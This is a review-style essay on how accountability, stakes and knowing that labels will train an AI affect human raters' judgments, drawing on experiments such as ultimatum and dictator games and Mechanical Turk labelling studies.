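Even the careful kind of accountability can make people's judgments worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 students to make predictions, such as the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also learned facts about Robert that were irrelevant to his grades, for example that he played tennis a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Irrelevant facts like these usually pull predictions towards the average, and they did so more strongly among participants who had to justify their predictions.

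Those participants also responded more to useful extra information, so they weren't just giving middling answers to be safe. Having to justify themselves made them use more of what they had read, but didn't make them better at telling which parts mattered. Similarly, a rater who has to defend her choice about ibuprofen might notice the warning about kidneys but also give weight to reply B's friendlier tone.

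Most of this evidence comes from students in laboratories. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting with employees of several advertising agencies and got quite different results. Accountability sometimes led the employees to stress information that would please the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Some well-known findings have also failed to replicate. In 1992 Simonson and Staw reported that people were less likely to keep investing in a failing project if they had to answer for how they made the decision, and more likely to if they had to answer for the result. Two later experiments with closely matched materials found neither effect, although the second put more pressure on people and had a larger sample. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) revisited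 a 2009 finding that accountability reduces people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. In their first two experiments, accountability made no difference, whether people answered for the process or for the result.

These failures concern particular biases in a large literature. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) found 266 accountability experiments published up to 2016. Still, the failures weaken the claim that judging people on their reasoning is reliably better than judging them on results. There is more support for the prediction that people lean towards an audience whose views they know, since the advertising staff did so too.

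### Managers rate higher when pay depends on it

Many employers have collected two sets of ratings of their staff, one to decide pay and promotion and another for research or training. In *Where all the Children are Above Average*, Jawahar and Williams (1998) combined 22 studies that varied the purpose of the ratings, with a total sample of 57,775. Ratings were 0.25 standard deviations higher when pay, promotion or a similar decision depended on them. If ratings follow a bell curve, that difference would move an average worker to about the 60th percentile. Jawahar and Williams put the difference at 0.32 after correcting for how unreliably ratings measure performance.

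Jawahar and Williams counted every study equally because three studies supplied 92% of the sample. Weighting by sample size would have raised the uncorrected figure to 0.40, mostly because of one study with a sample of 34,504. The effect also varied so much between studies that, by their estimates, it could reverse in some settings, though much of this variation followed a pattern.

| Larger effect | Standard deviations | Smaller effect | Standard deviations |
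|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 0.41 | Laboratories | 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations | 0.50 | Student raters | 0.22 |
| Rating a subordinate | 0.40 | Rating a superior | 0.09 |
| Observing the person live | 0.41 | Watching a video | −0.04 |

These figures include the correction. Some rest on few studies (six for laboratories and two for videos), and the rows overlap because the studies in which managers rate their own subordinates are mostly workplace studies. Still, the figures suggest why laboratory experiments can miss the effect of stakes. A student who rates a fictional employee "for promotion" knows that nobody will be promoted, so the experiment compares ratings made for two imaginary purposes.

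Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. Jawahar and Williams treat confidential research ratings as closer to what managers really think, because a manager who decides someone's pay may want to avoid an argument or reward a favourite. That is plausible, but the evidence they cite on accuracy is mixed. If research ratings are more accurate, they should agree better with how well people did in selection tests when they applied. Research ratings had a higher average correlation with job interviews than ratings used in decisions did (0.47 compared with 0.36), but a lower one with two tests of mental ability (0.57 compared with 0.83), although the 0.83 figure comes from only 581 people.

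A contractor who reviews a colleague's labels is in much the same position as a manager deciding on a raise if a bad review could get the colleague fired. The reviewer may let weak work pass, and the company would then overestimate the quality of its labels. Raters have no similar reason to be generous to a chatbot's replies, because a chatbot can't resent a low score.

Appraisals also show how generosity can distort comparisons. Suppose a manager would privately give two employees 5 and 6 out of 7, and adds 1.5 points to each when pay is at stake. The first gets 6.5, but the second can't get more than 7, so the gap between them falls from 1 point to 0.5. Employers have tried to prevent inflation with forced-choice forms, which make the manager choose between descriptions of an employee instead of giving a score. The effect was smaller with these forms (0.18, compared with 0.34 for ordinary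 scales), but only three studies used them and the difference could be due to chance. A pairwise label has the same advantage, because a rater can't favour both replies, though she can still favour the one her reviewer would like.

### Mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory

Radiologists reading mammograms in the clinic have more at stake than most raters. If they miss a cancer, a patient may die, and colleagues may later find the mistake. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms in a laboratory study, where their answers could no longer affect any patient. Each radiologist had already read some of the images in the clinic. The researchers compared the clinic and laboratory decisions about which women to call back for more tests.

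On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic (p = 0.035). They also differed less from one another there (p < 0.01). Similarly, real money often made answers less scattered in the experiments that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that software for detecting possible cancers was available only for the clinic readings. Such software could make radiologists more accurate and more likely to agree with each other, whatever they felt was at stake. The clinic results therefore don't show that real patients made the radiologists more careful.

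Soh and colleagues tried to keep the information the same. Ten specialists in New South Wales each reread about 200 examinations they had reported on in the past five years. They did this either at their usual workplace or in a laboratory that imitated it. When they could see each woman's earlier images, as they could in the clinic, the agreement between their new and old decisions was 0.72 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. For five other specialists who read one set twice under identical test conditions, the agreement was 0.77. Real patients therefore made little difference to the decisions beyond ordinary inconsistency, which supports the first view.

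Accuracy was, if anything, higher in the test than in the clinic, but the selection of cases made this likely. In four of the fifteen comparisons between a specialist's clinic and test readings, the overall score improved significantly, and in none did it fall significantly. A standard set held ten cancers that the specialist had caught in the clinic and ten that the specialist had missed, so the clinic detection rate for the set was fixed at 50%. A specialist who normally catches more than half of cancers should do better on a second reading just by chance. The five other specialists, who had not read their set before, typically caught 70% of the cancers.

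The two studies don't settle whether radiologists judge better when patients depend on them. They suggest that anyone comparing real and practice judgments should first make sure that people have the same information for both. A rater who can look up drug interactions during ordinary work but not during a qualification test will seem more careful when her labels count, even if the stakes don't affect her.

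### Which checks resemble a known audience

Gold labels, agreement scores and written reasons are all ways to hold raters accountable for their work, but raters can learn more about what the checker wants from some than from others.

A gold label is the employer's own answer, so a rater who can guess that answer is judging for an audience with known views. This is harmless when the answer is a fact, such as the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen, because a rater who matches the employer is then also right. On the choice between the cautious and direct replies, a high score may show only that the rater has learned the employer's taste. Companies can't entirely avoid revealing what they want, because they have to give raters instructions, and telling raters which gold items they got wrong reveals more.

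Gold items are also usually a small part of the work. *Does accountability always work?* (Roddel, 2021) describes University of Notre Dame research on why people who are held accountable only some of the time struggle to keep setting aside their biases from one decision to the next. If raters can recognise the gold items, their accuracy on those may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the rest.

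With agreement scores, the audience is the other raters. Let q be the share of them that a rater expects to choose the cautious reply. Then

chance of matching another rater = q if she chooses the cautious reply, and 1 − q if she chooses the direct one

To score well, a rater should choose the reply she thinks most others will choose, even if she prefers another. If she has no idea what they prefer, her own opinion may be her best guess, and the score gives her no reason to hide it. After a few weeks of feedback, she will probably know more about what they prefer.

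Suppose 60 raters in 100 prefer the cautious reply, and half of the other 40 choose it anyway to protect their own scores. The cautious reply now gets 80% of the labels, and the difference in reward between the two replies in the reward model grows from 0.41 to 1.39. The chance that two randomly chosen raters agree rises from 52% to 68%. If the company measures label quality by agreement, it would see an improvement even though the labels had become a less accurate record of what raters think.

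Requiring written reasons comes closest to meeting the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock describe, but reviewers would have to grade whether the reasons fit the two replies, and raters would have to be unable to tell which reply a reviewer prefers. The order also matters, because the experiment on policy opinions suggests that a rater who picks a reply before writing her critique will mostly defend her choice. Her critique may show that she misread a reply, but it won't fairly present the case for the one she rejected.

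Asking for reasons before the choice avoids that problem but risks making raters conform, since only the people who wrote their thoughts first moved towards a partner whose views they knew. A company whose preferences are obvious may therefore get more independent labels by asking for the choice first, while one that hasn't revealed which reply it prefers should ask for the reasons first. However, people probably hold firmer opinions on the death penalty than on two chatbot replies, and a rater with a weaker opinion might conform in either order.

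Requiring raters to give reasons can also fail if they have a chatbot write them. Some contractors already use chatbots to do their work, and a fluent critique is one of the easiest parts to hand over. The rater then meets the requirement without doing the thinking it was meant to prompt.

### Separating care from imitation

Raters can score higher against gold labels either by becoming more careful or by learning to copy the employer. To tell which has happened, an experimenter would need a second standard and some pairs on which the checker is wrong.

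Suppose a company has two review teams, one that tends to favour cautious replies and another that tends to favour direct ones. The experimenter randomly assigns each rater to be checked by one of the teams or by neither, and truthfully tells those who will be checked which way their team leans. Pay stays the same for everyone, since bonuses would add another incentive. Independent pharmacists choose pairs of replies in which one contains a clear medical error, the cautious reply in half the pairs and the direct reply in the other half. The invented figures below show what each explanation predicts.

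| Share of correct labels | Team's lean favours the correct reply | Team's lean favours the wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 70% | 70% |
| Check makes raters more careful | 80% | 80% |
| Check makes raters imitate the team | 85% | 55% |

If the raters imitate their team, their accuracy over all the pairs stays at 70%, so the experimenter has to measure accuracy on each kind of pair separately. The raters should also judge some pairs in which both replies are medically sound. The experimenter can't score these choices as right or wrong, but if raters under the cautious team choose the cautious reply more often than raters under the direct team, the difference measures how much the checks changed their choices.

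To find out whether the raters have changed their minds or are only saying what the team wants, the experimenter could add a final batch and tell them, again truthfully, that nobody will check it. If they were only trying to please the team, the difference between the two groups should mostly disappear. If it persists, the raters have probably come to share the team's view, or at least got into the habit of choosing as if they did.

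## Whether knowing that the data will train an AI changes what people do

A rater with training awareness knows she is teaching a machine to make choices like hers, unlike the people who redirected a shock or defended an opinion on the death penalty. Two research teams, one in the United States and one in Germany and France, have tested how this awareness affects people. The American team compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who didn't. The European team told everyone about the training and varied how much each person's choices counted and whom those choices would affect.

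Both teams used games about dividing money. These games resemble labelling less than comparing two chatbot replies would, but players have to give up money to influence the AI, so researchers can see whether they are willing to do so.

### Rejecting money to teach an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, even though this loses them money. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tests whether people reject more of these offers when an AI is learning from their answers.

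In the first experiment, 213 online participants each answered 24 offers to split $10. The screen attributed half of the offers to an AI and half to another participant. Each offer gave the participant between $1 and $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. They told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI that they would face in a follow-up session. They told the other 103 about the follow-up session but did not mention training.

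People who knew about the training rejected more of the unfair offers (p = 0.01) but about as many of the fair ones (p = 0.58). Knowing about the training affected responses to unfair offers more than responses to fair ones (p = 0.003). The published statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations for unfair offers. Uneven shifts like this matter most for a reward model, because a model fitted to these answers would learn a larger gap between a $2 offer and a $5 offer than people's ordinary behaviour supports.

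Rejecting low offers is a sensible way to teach an AI to make fairer ones. Suppose a developer programs an AI to keep as much money as it can. If people accept an offer of $2 out of $10 four times in five, the AI keeps $8 × 0.8 = $6.40 on average, which is more than the $5 it would keep from an even split. If they accept only half the time, it keeps $4 on average and does better by offering $5. The participants didn't know that the AI worked this way, because Treiman and colleagues told them nothing about how it would learn. The researchers suspect that people would reject more offers if they knew the AI was programmed to maximise its own earnings.

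The participants might also have acted out of self-interest. Their bonus was 5% of the amount they received in one randomly chosen round, and it would rise to 15% in the follow-up session. An AI that offered them $5 instead of $2 in that session would earn them another 45 cents if that round was chosen. Treiman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 335 people, in which 127 expected to face the AI themselves, 107 knew that only other participants would face it, and 101 heard nothing about training.

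Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. People who expected to face the AI did not clearly differ from those who didn't (p = 0.69), and the data rule out a difference of more than about 0.3 standard deviations. The prospect of getting better offers from the AI they trained therefore can't explain most of the increase. People may still have hoped that others would train a fair AI for them in return. Treiman and colleagues suggest testing this by removing the follow-up session, so that nobody could gain from other people's training.

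This time, people in the training groups also accepted fewer of the fair offers, mainly because they turned down more offers of $4. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no clear difference in either experiment.

Participants gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), the university's report on the later experiments, describes payouts of $1 to $6, but participants in the 2023 experiments received only a twentieth of the amount from one round. A $3 offer was worth 15 cents if its round counted. Only one round in 24 counted, so someone who rejected every unfair offer lost 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues cite earlier findings that people accept more unfair offers when the sums are larger, so the effect of training might shrink if rejecting unfair offers cost more.

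The small sacrifice in these experiments is realistic for raters, though. A rater usually gives up nothing by choosing the cautious ibuprofen reply over the direct one, so even a weak wish to influence the chatbot could be enough to change her choice. The experiments are weaker evidence that people would make a larger sacrifice, such as spending an unpaid minute reading each reply to the end.

### The webcam on the screen

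Unlike the control group, people in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, and the words "Offer used to train AI" just before the offer. The picture was there to remind them of the training, but a webcam also suggests that someone is watching. People who feel watched may want to look principled, and turning down an insulting offer lets them do that while giving up little money.

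The webcam could also explain why it didn't matter who would face the AI, because both training groups saw the same picture. Treiman and colleagues point out that people may feel less pressure to do what an experimenter expects when they take part online, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out. The reminder may also have changed what people did simply because it appeared 24 times and kept them thinking about whether the offers were fair.

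A better control group would have seen the same webcam in every round with the words "Offer recorded for research". Without that control, the 2023 experiments show that people's choices change when they are told about training, constantly reminded of it and given a hint that someone is watching, but they can't separate the effects of the three. A company would need to know the separate effects to predict how its raters would react to one sentence in their instructions.

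### After the training ended

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU. People again changed their behaviour to train an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from it.

The researchers invited participants to play again days later and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one continued to behave as they had during training. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

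This counts against the idea that people were misreporting tactically. Someone who rejects a $3 offer only to influence an AI should accept it once there is no AI to influence. The later session works like the unchecked final batch proposed at the end of the previous section. People may have kept rejecting such offers out of habit, but 24 rounds of thinking about fairness may also have changed which offers they considered fair, or they may have wanted to act consistently. The later session also included only people who accepted the invitation, and they may have taken the task more seriously than those who didn't.

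If raters behave the same way, a company can't get ordinary judgments from them just by saying that the next project is not for training. Someone who spent a month teaching a chatbot to be careful about medicines might still favour cautious replies when the company asks only which reply she would rather receive. The company would do better to ask people who never worked on the training project.

### Whether people calculate

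People who reject unfair offers while training an AI may have worked out how the AI will respond, or they may just dislike unfair offers more when they think of themselves as teachers. According to WashU, Kool thinks participants may not have been considering the future consequences.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) separated the two possibilities by changing what the AI learned. In three new experiments, the AI would learn to answer proposals instead of making them. Some participants knew that they would make proposals to it in a follow-up session, while others knew that different participants would.

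A participant who would face this AI herself would make more money by accepting every offer. She would get the money in the first session and teach the AI to accept low offers in the second. If it learned to accept $2 out of $10, she could propose to keep $8. Participants nevertheless rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI.

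The experiments show that people weren't simply maximising their own earnings, but they are weaker evidence about how carefully people thought. Someone who wants AI systems to reject greedy proposals could make the same decision after long reflection as someone acting on intuition. To distinguish intuition from a considered wish for fairness, the researchers would need evidence about how people decide, such as whether they choose differently when they have only a few seconds.

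The third view is that people try to steer an AI when they know they are training it, and these results support only part of it. People did behave differently when they knew about the training, but they kept doing so after it had stopped and when their choices taught the AI something that would cost them money. A rater who reads "your answers will train an AI" might likewise apply a stricter standard without trying to influence the chatbot.

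### People who know which button counts

Some people do plan how to influence what an AI learns. Treiman and colleagues recount the case of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to make racist and antisemitic remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The case shows that people will steer a system when they can see the results almost immediately, but it is little evidence of how common such people are, because a small group of determined users could have done most of the damage.

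Recommendation systems provide better evidence, since ordinary users teach them every day. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and told participants different things about how it chose songs. People told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people told that it relied mainly on how long they listened.

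Pressing a button more often isn't necessarily dishonest, since someone who enjoys a song may not bother to say so until she learns that it makes a difference. The team's survey contains clearer signs of misreporting. Nearly half of the participants said that they adapt their behaviour on real platforms to influence what they see, and some said they ignore things they like to avoid being shown too many similar ones. A platform that treats every skipped song as a sign of dislike will be wrong about what these users like.

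A listener has advantages over a rater because she is training a system for herself, quickly hears the results, and, in the experiment, knew which of her actions mattered. The closest case in AI training is a user who presses thumbs-down on an evasive answer because she hopes her own chatbot will become more direct. Her position is very different from that of a paid rater who doesn't know how the company combines her labels with thousands of others.

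### Sharing an algorithm with other people

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, tested what happens when people share the training of an algorithm. Students in Frankfurt took part online in pairs, and both students in each pair did five tedious search tasks to earn the points to be divided. One student, the dictator, then made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points with the other student, the receiver. In the conflict games, one option gave the dictator more and the other gave the receiver more.

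One of the 30 choices, drawn at random, determined what both players earned. An algorithm trained on the choices then predicted what the dictator would do in a 31st game, and that prediction determined a second payment, which made up about half of their earnings from the games. The average participant received about €14. Everyone knew about the algorithm before making any choices, but the researchers varied whose choices trained it and who was paid based on its prediction.

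| Whose choices trained the algorithm | Whose payment it decided | Dictators | Selfish choices in conflict games |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator's alone | Her own pair's | 34 | 66% |
| The dictator's and 99 other people's | Her own pair's | 29 | 80% |
| The dictator's and one other person's | Both pairs' | 34 | 80% |
| The dictator's alone | Another pair's | 30 | 69% |

Dictators were about 14 points more selfish when they trained the AI with 99 others than when they trained it alone. The groups were small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to 26 points. Over all 30 games, including those without a conflict, the shares were 70% and 79%.

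Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much weight dictators gave to the receiver's money. When dictators were already ahead of the receiver, those who trained the algorithm alone gave it a weight of 0.39, meaning they would give up €1 if the receiver gained at least €1.54. Those who supplied 1% of the data gave it a weight of 0.25 and would give up €1 only if the receiver gained at least €2.95.

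Money might explain the difference, because a dictator who is one of 100 can hardly affect her own payment in the 31st game and might take more in the other 30 to make up for it. To test this, the researchers had some dictators train an algorithm that paid only another pair. These dictators had no influence over their own second payment, but they alone were responsible for someone else's. They chose selfishly 69% of the time, close to the 66% among those who trained an algorithm for themselves.

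The groups are so small that this comparison is consistent with a difference of up to 10 points in one direction or 15 in the other. A more informative comparison is between the dictators who trained an algorithm for another pair and those who supplied 1% of the data, because both groups had little influence on their own second payment. The difference is about 12 points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 23. This supports the researchers' conclusion that people became more selfish because they felt less responsible, though the interval only narrowly excludes zero.

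The group that shared with just one other person provides a further check. The researchers had registered a plan to study 60 dictators in this group and recruited 61, but they analysed only the 34 who took part during the same period as the other groups. That makes the groups more comparable but leaves out almost half of this group's data. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval kept the main conclusion when they published the study in a journal as *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (2025), and added that effects on other pairs don't explain the result either.

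A second conclusion in the 2022 version is much less secure. Klockmann and colleagues found that dictators who expected the algorithm to choose selfishly were more selfish themselves when they had substantial influence, but not when they supplied 1% of the data. The researchers suggest that people with so little influence don't need to believe that others are selfish to excuse themselves. But chance could explain the difference. Each extra selfish prediction went with a rise of 13.5 points in selfish choices among people who trained an algorithm for another pair and 5.3 points among those who supplied 1%, and both the estimates and the gap between them are uncertain. Participants also made their predictions after their choices, so selfish people may just have assumed that others were like them.

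### When the dictator might get the receiver's share

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used the same 30 games to test whether people choose differently when their data will affect strangers in the future. Some dictators learned that their choices would also help train the algorithm for a pair in a later session. Others learned this and would also receive half of whatever the algorithm paid the later dictator. In a further group, this extra payment had a 50% chance of depending on the later receiver's earnings instead.

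| What the dictator knew | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflict games | Seconds per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm would pay only her own pair | 34 | 70% | 66% | 11.4 |
| It would also affect a later pair | 34 | 71% | 68% | 11.9 |
| She would also get half of the later dictator's payment | 30 | 73% | 73% | 9.9 |
| She might get half of the later receiver's payment instead | 31 | 59% | 48% | 13.9 |
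| No later pair, but the algorithm's payments to her and her receiver might be swapped | 32 | 64% | 58% | 12.3 |

Telling dictators about the later pair made no visible difference to their share of selfish choices across all games, which went from 70% to 71%, although the data can't exclude a fall of about 7 points. The share fell to 59% among dictators who might get a payment based on the later receiver's earnings, compared with 73% among those who were sure to get one based on the later dictator's earnings. The first group also took 41% longer over each choice.

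Self-interest explains part of this. A dictator who might be paid like a receiver has a reason to teach the algorithm to treat receivers well. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that someone in this group who cared only about her own money would choose the selfish option in 80% of the games, and that her choices would look as if she gave the receiver's money a weight of 0.1. The weight rose by 0.16 when the dictator was ahead of the receiver and by 0.29 when she was behind. Given the size of the groups, only the rise of 0.29 is clearly larger than self-interest would predict, so dictators seem to have become more considerate than their own risk required, at least towards receivers who were already better off.

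It is less clear that these dictators were thinking of the later pair. The best test compares them with dictators who faced a swap within their own pair but had no later pair to consider. In conflict games, 48% of choices were selfish when there was a later pair and 58% when there wasn't (p = 0.039). After correction for multiple comparisons, this difference met only a looser standard of evidence. The study therefore shows that a risk to oneself makes people less selfish, but it provides only weak evidence that concern for future strangers reduces selfishness further.

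A rater would be in a similar position if she learned that she or her family will use the chatbot. If she behaves like these dictators, this knowledge would prompt her to think about a patient with weak kidneys more than being told that thousands of strangers will rely on the answer would. She might also favour answers that suit her own health, which may be wrong for most patients.

### Why the two teams seem to disagree about other people

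Treiman and colleagues found that people gave up money to train an AI that only others would face. Klockmann and colleagues found that people made the same choices whether or not their data would affect a later pair. The two teams compared different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

In the ultimatum games, the control group knew nothing about training, so the experiment measured the effect of learning that an AI would use people's choices. In the dictator games, everyone knew this from the start. Even the dictators with no later pair were training an algorithm that would decide their own receiver's payment, so the later pair only added two people to those a dictator already affected. If the thought of training an AI makes people take fairness more seriously, telling them that it will affect more people may not change their choices much further.

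Both teams found that it made little difference whom the AI would later affect. Treiman and colleagues compared people who would face the AI themselves with people who trained it for others. Klockmann and colleagues compared dictators who trained an algorithm for their own pair with dictators who trained one for another pair.

The amount of money at stake also differed. Rejecting every unfair offer cost about 5 cents, while dictators chose how to divide payments of several euros, and some people who would pay 5 cents to make an AI fairer wouldn't pay a euro. The players' positions differed too. Someone who rejects $2 out of $10 is refusing to let another player take advantage of her, and may be acting out of anger as well as principle, while a dictator who chooses the generous option gives up an advantage of her own.

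The dictator games had no group that didn't know about the algorithm, so we can't tell whether people who trained it alone were unusually generous or people who shared the training were unusually selfish. Klockmann and colleagues note that dictators who trained an algorithm alone gave some positive weight to the receiver's money even when the receiver was ahead, which isn't what researchers usually observe. Perhaps being the only trainer made people more considerate than normal, and sharing the job brought them back to their ordinary behaviour. That would fit the ultimatum games, where people also became more concerned with fairness when they thought they were training an AI. But this evidence is only suggestive, because it compares these dictators with different people in other experiments.

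The two studies of dictators also use the same 34 people as the group that trained an algorithm alone for its own pair. If those 34 happened to be unusually generous, the effect of sharing would look too large in one study, and an effect of telling people about a later pair could be hidden in the other. This is less worrying because a different group of dictators, who trained an algorithm alone for another pair, were selfish almost as rarely.

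### Any chance of counting may not be enough

The formula in the second view implies that a rater who cares about the outcome should choose honestly, however small her chance of affecting it. The dictator games count against this claim, because a dictator who supplies 1% of the data still has some influence.

Let g be what the selfish option gains the dictator and ℓ what it costs the receiver. Let w be how much she values a euro for the receiver compared with a euro for herself, and p how much her choice counts in the algorithm's decision compared with its direct effect on the first payment. Then

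value of choosing selfishly = (1 + p)(g − wℓ)

p is 1 when she trains the algorithm alone and 0.01 when she is one of 100. As in the vote on trees, a smaller p reduces the stakes without changing which option she should prefer. Suppose the selfish option gains her €2 and costs the receiver €4, and w is 0.45. Choosing selfishly is then worth €0.40 to her if she trains the algorithm alone and about €0.20 if she is one of 100, so she should do it in both cases.

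The formula assumes that she cares only about how much each player gets. She may also mind being the person who taught a machine to be unfair. If avoiding that is worth €1 to her, the selfish option is worth €0.40 − €1 = −€0.60 when she is the only trainer, and she will choose the generous one. If she feels almost no responsibility when 99 others are involved, the selfish option is worth about €0.20, and she will choose it. These figures are invented, but they show how sharing the training with others can change her choice even though the original formula predicts no change.

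The results also suggest that responsibility doesn't shrink in proportion to influence. Dictators who shared the training with one other person were as selfish as those who shared it with 99, at 80% in both groups, give or take about 9 points. Under the formula, the only change that matters is from no influence to a little, but in these games it seems to be from being solely responsible to being one of two.

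The votes on baseball ticket stubs, which supported the formula, don't contradict this. The voters shared the decision with the rest of the room, whatever the chance that it would take effect, and nobody had to feel guilty about voting for what they wanted. The formula may work well when people choose between things they want for themselves and less well when a selfish option harms someone.

The selfish option for raters is to save time by not reading to the end, rather than to put their own money ahead of a patient's. A rater with little influence already has a reason to stop reading early, and feeling less responsible would give her a second. Telling her truthfully that her labels count might not remove that feeling if she knows that thousands of other people are labelling.

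Klockmann and colleagues recommend making individual responsibility explicit and salient to the people whose data trains algorithms. A company could do this by putting one pharmacist in charge of all the labels about painkillers. She would probably feel more responsible, and with no other raters to outvote, she would have little reason to exaggerate her ratings. But the chatbot's advice would reflect one person's idea of how cautious to be. The company could instead keep several raters and make each responsible for checking the facts in certain replies. One person would then be responsible for checking a warning about kidneys, while many would still decide which reply is better.

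### Separating training from the other explanations

An experiment combining the strengths of both research programmes could settle much of this. Everyone would play the same dictator games for the same money, and see the same webcam picture and a reminder of the same length in every round. A randomly chosen control group would read that the researchers were recording their choices. Everyone else would read that their choices would train an algorithm to decide payments for other people, and whether they were training it alone, with one other person or with 99.

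If people's values are settled, all the groups should choose alike. If any influence over the algorithm is enough to make people choose as they really want to, the control group should differ from the rest, but the number of other trainers shouldn't matter. If responsibility is what matters, people who train the algorithm alone should choose differently from the other groups, and people who share the training with even one other person should choose much like the control group.

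The researchers could test whether people are deliberately steering the algorithm by telling the training groups that it will learn from only half of the rounds, and marking those rounds on the screen. People who are generous only to influence the algorithm should become more selfish in the unmarked rounds. People who have formed a habit, or who think more about fairness after hearing about the training, should behave much the same in both kinds of round.

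The groups would have to be larger than those in Frankfurt. If dictators varied as much as they did in the conflict games there, the researchers would need about 150 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference, half the size of the one Klockmann and colleagues found. They should also repeat the experiment with payments of a few cents and of several euros, because people who will pay 5 cents to train a fair algorithm may stop when it costs them an hour's wages.

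## Whether labelling work shows the same effects

A worker who marks a photo or compares two chatbot replies mainly decides how much effort to make and how strict to be. Unlike the players in these games, she seldom has to choose between her own money and someone else's. In several experiments on paid labelling, researchers varied the stated purpose of the work, the question or the bonus.

### Work that helps research and work that nobody keeps

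Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk to click on the centre of each cell in medical images. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. All earned 10 cents for the first image and gradually less for later ones, down to 2 cents, and could stop after any image. One group watched a training video that thanked them for helping researchers identify tumour cells. A second group watched a video that mentioned only "objects of interest". A third group watched the same video as the second, but also read that the system would not save their work.

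| | Told it helped cancer research | Told nothing | Told their work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 845 | 798 | 828 |
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Cells marked within five pixels of the centre | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |

Hearing about cancer research made people do more work, for slightly less money per hour, but didn't clearly make them more accurate. The discard message made people less accurate without clearly changing how many images they labelled.

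The accuracy figures in the table give every worker equal weight. When every image gets equal weight instead, accuracy within two pixels is 7.2 points lower in the discard group than in the group told nothing (95% confidence interval about 3 to 11 points). This suggests the workers who labelled the most images became careless more often than the rest. In the cancer group, accuracy is 0.7 points higher by the same calculation, and the data can't exclude a gain of 4 points.

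In all three groups combined, people who had labelled more than ten images were about 14 points less accurate, probably because some of them were rushing. Yet according to *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic's researchers screened Mechanical Turk workers for "those who were most prolific" in an early project, and didn't filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality.

The discard message told workers both that their work would help nobody and that they would be paid whatever they did. Chandler and Kapelner suggest that workers had no reason to be careful if nobody would check the result. A survey at the end supports this explanation. The discard group rated the task's meaning 3.44 out of 5, close to the 3.54 from people told nothing, while the cancer group rated it 4.37. However, people who found the work pointless may have left before the survey.

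Each cell has one correct centre, so the experiment could measure how carefully people worked but not whether their values changed. It suggests that telling raters their labels will help patients may bring in more labels without making them more accurate. The message could still change the reward model, because it may appeal to some raters more than others. If half the raters on a project work in health care, and the message leads only them to label 40% more pairs, their share of the labels rises from 50% to 58%. This moves the chatbot towards their idea of caution without any rater changing their mind.

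### Asking about facts and asking about rules

A rater judging the two ibuprofen replies has to decide how strict to be, as well as take care. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that strictness depends on what the researchers ask. They invented four rules, each banning anything with at least one of three features, and chose 2,000 items for each rule. For every item, 20 Mechanical Turk workers who had not seen the rule said which features were present, and the researchers counted a worker's answer as a violation if it included any of the three. Another 20 workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then said which features it had.

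| Items | Banned features | Extra violations when workers were asked only about features |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of clothing | Much bare skin; text or pictures; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| Photos of meals | High in sugar; much fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Photos of dogs | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
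| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, the figure was 63%.

Arithmetic could produce part of the gap. Someone who wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time will wrongly report at least one of three about 14% of the time. But this can't explain all of it, because people who had read the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Question order doesn't explain the gap either. In a smaller check, people who knew the rule gave similar verdicts whether they answered the question about the violation first or last.

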